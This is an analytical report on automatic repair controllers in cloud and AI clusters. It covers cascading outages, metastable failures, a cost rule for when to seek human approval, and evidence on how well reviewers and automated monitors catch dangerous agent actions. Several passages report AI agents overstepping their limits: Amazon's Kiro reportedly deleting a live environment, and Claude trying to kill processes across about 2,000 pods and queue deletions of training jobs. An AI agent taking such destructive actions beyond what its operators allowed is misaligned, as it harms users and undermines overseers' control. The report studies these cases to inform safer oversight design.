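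The benchmarks also don't test agents that repair the infrastructure running their own model. An agent that evicted the node serving its model could stop before it finished the repair or checked whether it worked.

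## When has automatic repair made a failure worse?

Automatic repair has made several large cloud outages worse. This section describes three of them first. In the most recent of the three, engineers restored part of the service by switching off a repair system. All three happened on general cloud platforms, not AI clusters, and conventional software carried out every automatic repair. They are still relevant because AI systems run in the same kind of data centre, and the repair controllers for those systems also remove suspect machines and move the work elsewhere.

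### Amazon's storage failure, April 2011

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual disks and keeps copies of each one on several storage nodes. If a node loses contact with the node that holds its copy, it treats that node as failed and copies the data elsewhere. AWS calls this re-mirroring. Finding space for a new copy normally takes milliseconds.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) describes a failure that automatic repair made worse. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 21 April, engineers upgrading a network sent its traffic onto a backup network that was too small to carry it, and many storage nodes lost contact with one another at once. The engineers reversed the change, but the reconnected nodes searched for space to make new copies of their data instead of returning to the old ones. Nodes keep their existing data until a new copy is ready, so every repair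 needed extra space, and the cluster soon ran out. About 13% of the disks in the affected availability zone (a group of data centres meant to fail independently of others) stopped responding.

The nodes that found no space kept searching without waiting long enough between attempts. The many connections this created triggered a rare bug that crashed storage nodes, and each crash left more disks in need of new copies. Meanwhile, requests to create disks in the failing zone used up processing capacity that the whole region shared, so customers in other zones saw errors too.

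Engineers contained the damage in stages. At 2:40 a.m. they blocked the creation of new disks in the affected zone, and at 8:20 they began cutting the failing cluster off from the region's control software. The cluster stopped deteriorating at 11:30, when they found a way to stop the nodes from searching. It still needed space, so staff physically moved servers from elsewhere in the region, but the block on searching made it harder for them to join. AWS restored most of the disks by the following afternoon but never recovered 0.07% of the zone's disks in a consistent state.

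AWS afterwards added spare capacity and changed the software so that nodes concentrate on reconnecting to their old copies after a large interruption.

### Azure's leap-day outage, February 2012

Microsoft's Azure cloud platform grouped its servers into clusters of about 1,000, each with its own controller. When a server failed, the controller recreated that server's virtual machines (software computers that share a physical one) on healthy servers. According to Microsoft's report, this "service healing" spread a software bug on leap day 2012.

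Each new virtual machine ran a program that had to create a security certificate valid for a year. The program set the expiry date by adding one to the year, which gave 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist. The program then quit, and the platform's software responded.

1. The server waited 25 minutes for a signal from the virtual machine, then restarted it.
2. After three timeouts on a new virtual machine, the server reported a hardware fault. Its designers had expected any software problem to produce an error message.
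3. The controller marked the server as faulty and moved its virtual machines to other servers.
4. Each move created a new virtual machine, which needed a certificate and failed in the same way. The healthy server then looked faulty as well.

A limit on the number of faulty servers stopped the automatic repair before it could take down whole clusters. Clusters that were installing an update reached this limit first, 75 minutes after the bug appeared. Engineers found the bug about an hour and a half later and stopped customers worldwide from starting or changing services.

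The engineers then caused a second outage, which did more damage to seven clusters than the automatic healing had. Those clusters were at an early stage of the update, and the engineers rushed a fix to all their servers at once instead of in the usual stages. They had tested the fix on one server but hadn't checked the network connection. It included an incompatible networking component, so every virtual machine in those clusters went offline, including the ones that had been working.

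### Amazon's DNS failure, October 2025

DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the database's DNS records, which translate a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. The software updates these records constantly, partly to route traffic around failed hardware.

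One component writes plans for routing traffic. Three identical programs, called Enactors, apply the plans independently so that one can fail without stopping the system, but that night two of them interfered with each other.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
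3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date.
4. The other Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. This removed every address for the database and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but customers still couldn't start new servers. The software that manages AWS's physical servers needs regular contact with each one, which it had lost while the database was down. It now tried to reconnect to all of them, but this took so long that the attempts expired and went back into the queue. Engineers had no procedure for this. From 4:14 they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines, and by 5:28 the system had recovered.

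A third failure followed in the load balancers, which spread requests over groups of machines. New servers came into service before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy machines failed their health checks. The system removed them, then put them back when the next check succeeded. The repeated changes overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers disabled the failover at 9:36, and the healthy machines returned and the connection errors stopped.

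AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect. Checking the plan's age at each change, instead of only once at the start, would probably have prevented the initial failure.

### Did an AI agent cause an outage at Amazon?

The best-known case involving an agent is much harder to assess because Amazon has not published a technical account. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI tool had caused an AWS outage in December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had deployed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing an outage that lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who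 told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention".

Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the incident briefly interrupted one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption and calls the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

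These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and those permissions made the deletion possible. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same choice, but nothing published shows how likely that was. Kiro was also changing a software environment, so the case is weak evidence about how agents handle faulty chips.

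After several later outages on its shopping site, Amazon wrote in a blog post, quoted by Fortune (2026), that only one had involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Like the delayed Enactor, the agent relied on stale information, and having a person carry out the change did not prevent the mistake.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, treats an agent that responds to alerts as another form of control-system automation. He considers agents the most complex software ever built and expects them to cause new kinds of incident, though there is little public evidence for this so far.

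### How removing machines overloads the rest

When a controller removes a server, the remaining servers have to do its work. If servers are busy for a share u of the time and the controller removes a share f of them, the load on the rest becomes

u / (1 − f).

If servers are 80% busy, removing 15% of them raises the load on the rest to 94% (0.80/0.85), and removing 20% raises it to 100%.

| Load before | 10% removed | 15% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
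|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 71% | 75% | 86% |
| 70% | 78% | 82% | 88% | 100% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 114% |
| 90% | 100% | 106% | 113% | 129% |

Servers usually run into trouble well below 100% load. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one server, a request takes on average 1/(1 − load) times as long as the work alone. That is five times as long at 80% load and 17 times at 94%. A health check with a fixed time limit may then fail on a server whose only problem is the extra work. If the controller removes that server too, the load on the others rises again.

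This calculation matters most for AI systems that serve users, because requests keep arriving after a fault. A training job has no such queue.

A Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 followed a similar course. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* summarises the company's preliminary report. A group of network servers already had about 14% of its capacity unavailable when a routine failover sent it more traffic. A hidden software defect made some of the servers unresponsive, and redirecting their traffic spread the problem until more than 80% had stopped responding. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause.

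With 14% of capacity missing, each remaining server must carry 16% more traffic, before the failover adds any. If these servers had been 80% busy, they would have reached 93%. The published summary doesn't include Microsoft's actual load, and the defect could have brought servers down at a lower load.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Amazon's server-management software stayed overloaded after the database had recovered. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for this pattern, in which a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone.

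When automatic repair makes a failure worse, retries are usually the cause. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Other work on the machines temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, users' software sends them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. The timeouts continue after capacity returns to 1,000, because the load is now higher than that.

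Huang and colleagues also calculate the load below which this can't happen:

C / (w_L × w_C)

Here C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If retries can at most double the load and don't affect capacity, the service in the example is safe below 500 requests per second. At 700, it works normally but is vulnerable. If the software allows two retries per request, w_L is 3 and the safe limit falls to 333.

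Few operators would leave two-thirds of their machines idle to stay below that limit. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko argues that they can reasonably accept some vulnerability and focus on reducing the risk.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 probable metastable failures, including the April 2011 storage outage. They also studied one at Twitter from the inside. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable failures. Engineers ended more than half of the incidents by reducing the load directly, because fixing the original trigger wasn't enough.

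The feedback can also come from the repair controller. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an incident at a large gaming platform. A controller was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server missed its regular "heartbeat" signal, the controller put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats too. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so the controller removed overloaded servers before their replacements were ready. The replacements then became overloaded as well. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

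The researchers' solution is to delay each removal by more than the time needed to wake a server plus the heartbeat time limit. If waking takes 60 seconds and the limit is 10, the controller waits more than 70 seconds before putting the suspected server to sleep. They prove that this version recovers, assuming that the crashes eventually stop and that servers recover as soon as enough of them are active.

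Delaying the removal of suspect hardware is safe only if the hardware does no harm in the meantime. A slow server that answers user requests can stay until its replacement is ready, but a chip that may be corrupting a training run should stop contributing to it at once, even if the job has to wait for a spare.

### When one cause looks like many broken machines

In 2011 an automatic repair controller mistook a network error for the loss of many storage nodes, and in 2012 another mistook a date error for many faulty servers. Both controllers judged each machine separately. A repair that works for one broken machine can be harmful when hundreds appear to break together, because the spare capacity runs out or the replacements fail for the same reason.

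Several alarms close together can indicate a shared cause. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 servers has 6.5 hardware failures a day, the rate in the larger cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied. It would average 0.34 failures in any 75 minutes. If failures were independent, the chance of five or more in that time would be about one in 36,000. A controller that detects five should check for a problem with the network, the power supply or a recent software change before it treats the servers as faulty.

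The shared cause can also be physical. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a case in which the air conditioning failed, a processor overheated, and a thermal controller put the machine to sleep to cool it. The load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, so it overheated again. Each controller worked correctly but lacked information the other had.

Automatic repair can make this kind of mistake in AI clusters too. Most of the illegal memory accesses in ByteDance's large jobs came from the engineers' own code. A controller that evicted a node after each one would have used up the warm standbys without fixing the bug, because the standbys would have run the same code. ByteRobust guards against this by rolling back code. No operator appears to have published an account of a cascade in an AI training cluster comparable to the cloud outages.

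A language-model agent might recognise a shared cause that no rule covers, for example by reading about a recent update in the logs. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates Claude very highly at reading logs, but warns in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) that it still struggles to separate correlation from causation. This weakness would matter most in an outage with a shared cause, because thousands of symptoms appear together.

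### Do these outages count against automatic repair?

These cases show that automatic repair can make a failure worse, but not that it does more harm than good overall. Companies investigate their worst outages and publish the findings, while successful repairs go unnoticed. AWS lists only seven major events between August 2019 and October 2025. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped 466 times, and only three of those stops required significant manual work.

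Small harms also go unreported, such as when a controller evicts a healthy node or a restart returns a defective chip to service. Published outage reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating either the benefits or the harms of automatic repair.

A rough calculation shows how large the benefits of automatic repair could be. Suppose a company runs ten training jobs on 1,200 nodes each and 0.2% of the nodes fail per day, which makes 8,760 failures a year. If automatic repair gets a job running again ten minutes sooner than an engineer would, it saves 200 node-hours per failure, or about 1.75 million a year. A cascade that stopped all 12,000 nodes for 15 hours would lose 180,000 node-hours. Even with nine such outages a year, automatic repair would save more node-hours than it lost.

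This calculation counts only computing time. It leaves out lost data, like the disks that AWS couldn't restore in 2011, and any harm to people who depend on the service. It also assumes that the outages wouldn't have happened without automation, which is often unclear. On leap day 2012, new virtual machines would have failed even if the controller had never moved any, but fewer healthy servers would have looked faulty.

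A fair test would need a record of every automatic repair, including the uneventful ones, and of near misses, such as times when a limit stopped the controller. For each repair, the record should show the machine time saved or lost, or the failed requests prevented or caused. Engineers would also have to test evicted machines to see which were really faulty.

The test would also need a comparison. A company could randomly assign some clusters to let the controller act alone and others to require approval. It would have to assign whole clusters because a repair on one machine can overload its neighbours, and comparing individual repairs would miss this.

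Cascades are also rare, so the test would take a long time. Even if each repair were independent of the others, a company would need about 30,000 repairs without a cascade to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. At 24 repairs a day, that would take almost three and a half years.

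## When is it right to act without human approval?

Asking a person to approve a repair costs most when failures are frequent. If a job runs for an average time M between failures and each failure stops it for a time T, the share of time it loses is

T / (M + T).

For a job on 131,072 GPUs, Kokolis and colleagues project a failure every 0.23 hours, or 828 seconds. The fastest system that Kim and colleagues compared with Leto on their largest model recovered in 88 seconds. If it took no longer at this scale, recovery would take up 9.6% of the job's time. (Kim and colleagues give 10.6% because they divide 88 by 828, which counts the recovery as part of the 828 seconds.) If the job waited ten minutes for an engineer to approve each repair, the waiting would take up 42% of its time.

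| Running time between failures | 88-second recovery | Ten-minute wait | One-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 828 seconds (projection for 131,072 GPUs) | 9.6% | 42% | 81% |
| 4 hours (hardware failures in Llama 3's training) | 0.6% | 4% | 20% |
| 10 hours (1,200 nodes, 0.2% failing per day) | 0.2% | 1.6% | 9% |

Most jobs are much smaller than the first one, so they lose little time to the same wait. A company training on 1,200 nodes could have an engineer approve every repair and lose less than 2% of its time if someone always answered within ten minutes. At night, an answer could take an hour. Malik reports that agents cut the time to resolve common network incidents from hours to minutes, but that saving includes time people spent on diagnosis as well as any wait for approval.

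When a model serves users, the effect of waiting for approval depends on spare capacity. If the other copies of the model can handle the extra requests, an engineer can take an hour to decide without affecting anyone. If they can't, requests fail until she decides.

### Weighing the wait against a mistake

Suppose that a proposed repair has a probability p of being wrong, and that a wrong repair does harm H. Acting at once costs pH on average. Asking a reviewer costs W, the loss from waiting, and she may still miss the mistake. If she catches a share c of wrong repairs, asking costs W + p(1 − c)H. Acting without approval is therefore better when

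W > p × c × H.

Waiting for approval and acting alone cost the same when the harm from a wrong repair, H, equals W/(p × c), where W is the cost of the wait, p is the chance that a proposed repair is wrong, and c is the share of wrong repairs the reviewer catches. Suppose a stopped job wastes $20,000 of hardware time per hour, approval takes ten minutes, 5% of proposed repairs are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those. The wait costs $3,333, so the break-even harm is $3,333/(0.05 × 0.5), or about $133,000. If a wrong repair would do less damage than that, the controller should act alone.

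Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100, a common NVIDIA GPU, from October 2026. At that price, the $20,000 an hour pays for about 4,400 GPUs. Other providers charge less. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article, cites rental rates of $2 to $3 an hour, and at $3 the same sum pays for about 6,700 GPUs.

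The rule leaves out the reviewer's own time and the chance that she rejects a correct repair, both of which favour acting alone. It also ignores the possibility that one mistake leads to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a formula for how much an agent should do without review. If the agent takes a share a of its actions alone, the average cost per action is

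(1 − a) × c_r + a × h × (1 + βa),

where c_r is the cost of reviewing an action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β measures how strongly mistakes spread. When h is less than c_r, the cost is lowest at a = (c_r − h)/(2βh), or at full autonomy if that value exceeds 1. In the book's example, h is a third of c_r and the best share is 0.78, which implies a β of 1.28. People should then review about a fifth of the actions.

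With a review cost of $30 and an expected harm of $10, reviewing a fifth of the actions costs $22.19 per action, compared with $22.80 for reviewing none and $30 for reviewing all of them. This saves very little over no review, but the formula treats all actions as equally risky. Reviewing the riskiest fifth should save much more, so which actions are reviewed probably matters more than how many.

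### Who estimates the chance of error?

The break-even rule needs a value for p, which an agent could estimate itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should act only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost. If escalation costs $3,333 and an error costs $133,333, this threshold is 97.5%. The break-even rule gives 95% for the same amounts because it assumes that the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, while their formula assumes that the reviewer is always right.

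*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also accounts for the reviewer's reliability. At the last step of a task, a junior agent should ask a senior one only if its own confidence is below the senior's reliability minus the cost of asking, measured as a share of the loss from an error. If the senior is right 90% of the time and asking costs 2.5% of that loss, the junior should finish alone if its confidence is at least 87.5%.

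These thresholds work only if the agent's confidence is accurate, and it often isn't. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed in caution. One was equally likely to act or escalate when its accuracy was 53%, while another reached that point only at 92%. Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and letting it reason longer raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%.

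The tests didn't involve infrastructure, and newer models may be better at judging themselves. Still, an operator can more safely estimate p from the record of past repairs, counted separately for each type of fault.

### Five repairs compared

The result of the break-even rule varies widely between repairs. Unless stated otherwise, the estimates below assume a ten-minute wait and the job that wastes $20,000 an hour.

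The controller should restart a crashed training process without human approval. If the restart is a mistake, the job usually crashes again and repeats some work, which costs thousands of dollars. That is far less than the harm that would justify waiting for approval. The exception is when a chip is suspected of silent corruption, because a restart would put it back into use.

Restarts are riskier for services that hold data in memory. Cai and colleagues use a reversibility scale on which restarts score lowest, at 0.10, below draining a service (0.20), shifting traffic (0.30) and limiting requests (0.45). A score of 0.10 would be far too low for a training job, because it can return to a checkpoint.

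Wrongly evicting a healthy eight-GPU node and keeping it out for three days of tests costs about $2,600 at Nebius's price. It also leaves the faulty machine in the job, and if this causes another ten-minute stop, the total cost is about $5,900. At that cost, waiting for a human reviewer is worthwhile only if more than 56% of evictions are wrong, even if the reviewer catches every mistake. This applies only to evicting one node at a time, because a controller that evicts dozens within minutes can run out of spares or overload the remaining machines, as in the cloud outages described earlier.

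Switching a deployed model to a lower-precision number format takes little machine time, and the operator can reverse it. But it may change how the model answers, including whether it refuses harmful requests. A controller can make the switch alone if the developer has already tested and approved that format. Otherwise, a person needs to decide.

**Updating firmware.** Faulty firmware, the low-level software built into a device, can leave a machine unable to start until a technician repairs it. But the update is rarely urgent, because once a standby has replaced the node, the job is running again and W is close to zero. Approval is therefore worthwhile even if the risk is small. In many repairs, the controller can likewise do the urgent, reversible part at once and let a person decide on the rest.

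**Erasing storage.** Full disks and file-system errors made up about 9% of the incidents at ByteDance, so a controller might well try to free space. Suppose it could delete the only checkpoints of a 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs, which used about 21 million GPU-hours, worth roughly $96 million at Nebius's price. Leaving a job of this size idle for ten minutes while a reviewer checks the deletion would cost about $12,300. Assuming the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, automatic deletion would save money only if it destroyed such checkpoints less than once in about 3,900 deletions. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 12,000 deletions without a mistake. Moving the files to other storage is better because they can then be restored.

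| Repair | Harm if wrong | Urgency | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a training process | Repeated work | High | Controller |
| Evict one node | Idle machine, perhaps another crash | High | Controller |
| Evict many nodes together | No spares left, overload | Varies | A person, above a set number |
| Lower precision | Changed answers for users | Varies | Controller for tested formats, otherwise a person |
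| Update firmware | Machine that won't start | Low after eviction | A person |
| Erase storage | Permanent loss of data | Usually low | A person |

Malik's system also sorts actions by risk into read-only, low-risk, high-risk and destructive. It separately defines several levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only suggests actions. At successively higher levels, it can act after approval, act with a review afterwards, and handle approved categories of incident without human involvement. At the highest, it can also revise its own procedures.

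### Where money is the wrong measure

The break-even rule can give the wrong answer if it leaves out some of the harms. The operator pays for idle hardware, but a bad repair may mostly hurt the people who use the model. An operator who counts only its own losses will therefore let the system act without approval too often. Where lives depend on the hardware, the law may also require a person's involvement regardless of the break-even calculation.

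Comparing averages can also overlook a loss that a company couldn't survive. Suppose one repair in 10,000 would cause a loss of $50 million, and a reviewer would prevent half of these losses. Review would then save an average of $2,500 per repair, less than the $3,333 cost of waiting, so under the rule the system should act alone. At 24 repairs a day, the company would lose $50 million about once every 14 months, which a large company might accept but a small one might not survive even once.

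Some harms are hard to quantify. Wiping a failed machine may destroy the only evidence of why it failed. Disabling a monitor to stop false alarms can hide the next fault, and the damage then depends on what that fault is.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that an agent hand a decision to a person, whatever the estimated downsides, if a rule forbids the action, the action is irreversible, or the agent is uncertain whether it may act. The agent would describe the action, name the rule that stopped it, and explain its reasoning.

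There is strong reason to treat irreversible actions differently, because if the system misjudges their harm, the mistake can't be corrected. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm. An overheating chip may be permanently damaged within minutes, and a job with silent corruption may replace its last good checkpoint with a bad one. In such cases, the controller should be free to stop the work and protect the existing checkpoints without asking, since a person can restart the job later.

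### A model that can wait or do nothing

The break-even rule compares acting with asking, but a controller may do better to gather more evidence or leave the system alone. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that has these options. A language model can propose repairs, but the controller, a learned policy, decides whether to carry them out.

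For each incident, the controller chooses among suitable repairs from a list of twelve, escalating to a person, waiting for more evidence and deliberately doing nothing. It scores 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial fix or an escalation, and a negative amount for a repair that fails or makes matters worse. It tries to solve

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ ε.

E means the average over possible outcomes, and t numbers the decisions. r_t is the score for each decision, and c_t counts false repairs. The factor γ gives later decisions less weight. The operator sets ε, the acceptable level of false repairs, which was 0.10 in the main test. The controller learns from records of past incidents because trying repairs on a live system could cause an outage.

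When an incident occurs, the controller takes four steps.

1. It estimates the blast radius, reversibility and uncertainty of each possible repair. Reversibility here is the predicted chance of undoing the repair within an allowed time, and uncertainty is how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome.
2. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on even one of these risks. The limits depend on the situation.
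3. It ranks the remaining repairs, giving 60% of the weight to results from the eight most similar past incidents and 40% to a learned estimate of each repair's value.
4. It compares the best repair with the estimated benefit of escalation, which depends on factors such as the importance of the service and how busy the on-call staff are. If no repair has passed the limits, it escalates or waits.

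The separate limits are useful because two repairs with the same chance of success can carry very different risks. In an example from Dai and colleagues, restarting a database and clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies) might each have a 70% chance of fixing the incident. A controller that considered only the chance of success would rank them equally. But restarting the database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

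In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. A fixed-rule runbook selected a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and disrupted six other services. The controller rejected the restart because its irreversibility (1 minus its reversibility) was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

The restart exceeded the limit by only 0.04, so a slightly different estimate would have allowed it. Such estimates vary widely between systems. Draining connections had a reversibility of 0.88 here, while Cai and colleagues scored it at 0.20. An operator therefore has to measure these values on its own system instead of copying them from a paper.

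### How much did the limits help?

| | Constrained controller | Runbook | Language model without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents resolved | 78.6% | 76.1% | 72.4% |
| False repairs | 11.2% | 18.3% | 21.4% |
| Decisions escalated | 36.5% | 0% | 0% |

The controller resolved more incidents with fewer false repairs, but it also had much more human help. Its 78.6% resolution rate includes incidents that people resolved after it escalated them, whereas the runbook and the language model never escalated.

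Escalation alone could explain most of the fall in false repairs. The constraint is based on the rate of false repairs over all decisions, including escalated ones. If the reported rates are calculated the same way, sending a random 36.5% of the runbook's decisions to people would have cut its rate from 18.3% to 11.6%, close to the controller's 11.2%. On the same assumption, about 17.6% of the repairs that the controller carried out itself were false, only slightly below the runbook's 18.3%.

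A fairer test compared methods that each escalated about 34% of decisions. The full controller had a false-repair rate of 11.4%, compared with 14.1% for a version with a fixed escalation threshold and 13.8% to 14.8% for three other learned policies. This suggests that the controller is better than other learned policies at choosing which decisions to escalate. The comparison didn't include the runbook.

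Lowering ε, the operator's limit on false repairs, reduces them, but the operator can't rely on the rate staying below ε. With ε set at 0.05, the controller escalated 48.2% of decisions and still had a false repair rate of 7.8%. With ε at 0.20, it escalated 18.4% and had a false repair rate of 16.2%.

The controller escalates less when on-call staff are busy. It escalated 27.8% of decisions at half load and 2.8% at 80% load. This saves people's time during a busy week of unrelated faults. But staff are also busy during a large outage, when one cause can make many healthy machines look broken. The three risk limits still apply, but dozens of repairs could each stay within them and together do serious damage.

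Dai and colleagues ran the tests on an online ticket-booking application with 41 services and three servers. They injected one fault at a time, and none involved AI accelerators. The training data came from a simulated operator who made a quarter of the choices at random, so the controller hasn't learned from real engineers. The argument that it will stay within ε in use assumes that past records cover the situations it will meet, an assumption Dai and colleagues call "unverifiable in practice". A new kind of hardware fault would break that assumption. The results support setting separate limits for different risks, but they don't show what the limits should be in a real AI cluster.

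### Would a reviewer catch the mistake?

The strongest evidence against routine approval comes from a controlled study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code normally asked users to approve commands. In coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

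If a reviewer catches 13.6% of mistakes instead of half, the break-even harm in the earlier example rises from about $133,000 to $490,000. At 5%, it is $1.3 million. The rule favours acting alone more as the catch rate falls, but only because the reviewer catches fewer mistakes. The repair is just as dangerous as before, so an operator facing a high-risk repair should find a better check or leave it undone.

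These results may not apply to an on-call engineer. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product. An engineer who receives one proposal to evict 60 nodes will probably read it more carefully than a programmer reads her fiftieth command of the day. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this, since users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

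Another option is automated review. In the same study, a separate model that checked each command blocked 89% of the dangerous ones. It missed 116, and the testers had rejected only six of those, so a hurried person reviewing every command that passed the automated check would have caught about 5% of the remaining dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favourable result from an earlier test, in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

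One incident at Anthropic closely resembles an infrastructure repair gone wrong. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

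Other evidence suggests that constant requests wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak human review was a factor in 105. In 80 cases, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. An engineer asked to approve a repair likewise needs to know which jobs it would stop and how to undo it.

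*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who come to trust an automated system stop forming their own view and eventually lose the skill to do so. This can go on for a long time before a visible failure reveals it.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. In his simulation, a reviewer judges a set number of requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With that number set at 25 and 125 possible actions, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action for approval, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of them.

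The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it can't show that they do. Turan also found that reviewers may disagree about what is dangerous. Given the same 125 actions, a "cautious" reviewer marked 45 as safe and a "pragmatic" one marked 87, although both were language models playing a role.

Companies that sell agents have begun to favour asking for human approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to escalate only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome, while Anthropic and Perplexity have warned about approval fatigue. These companies benefit commercially when their agents interrupt people less, but the evidence on fatigue supports their position.

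An operator can't maximise both safety and speed by adjusting the threshold for automatic action. When Cai and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, people had to review 80% of actions. The harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but the rate of recovery within five minutes also fell, from 94% to 65%.

Operators can at least measure how good their reviewers are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among an agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches, which gives a direct estimate of c. The paper also recommends that reviewers have relevant expertise and gain nothing from approving the action, so an engineer under pressure to restart her own training job is a poor choice to approve the repair.

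### Who answers for the repair?

Human approval can also matter for reasons the break-even rule leaves out. If a repair destroys a customer's data, the customer can reasonably ask who decided to take that risk and why. Malik acknowledges that technical safeguards alone don't settle questions of accountability when agents act on critical infrastructure. On this view, a company should sometimes accept a slower repair so that a named person can consider it first and explain the decision later.

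The lack of evidence about agents strengthens this argument. Bilal and colleagues found 13 tested systems in which language models do operational work, five of which could propose or make changes. None of the five had been tested through the whole process, from proposal and independent checking to execution and rollback, or had an independently assessed way to undo its changes. They argue that an agent's authority should grow only as such evidence accumulates.

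An engineer who has 30 seconds to judge an unfamiliar command can't give it real consideration, so approving it doesn't make her meaningfully responsible for the result. Blaming her afterwards would hide the decision to put her in that position, and the managers who set up the process would deserve more of the blame.

For routine repairs, approving the rule in advance gives better accountability than approving each repair. After studying past cases and testing the rule, a named engineer could authorise a controller to evict up to two nodes an hour when their GPUs are no longer detected. She would have days to decide instead of seconds, and every later repair could be traced to her decision.

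Approving repairs in advance works well when a fixed rule selects the repair, because the engineer can see what she is authorising. It can also work for a language-model agent limited to a short list of tested actions, though she has to rely on measured error rates to judge how well the agent will choose among them. If the agent can write any command, she can't know what she has approved until the agent writes it. Commands from such an agent that could cause serious harm still need individual approval from someone with enough time and information to refuse.

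## What limits, records and reviews does automatic repair need?

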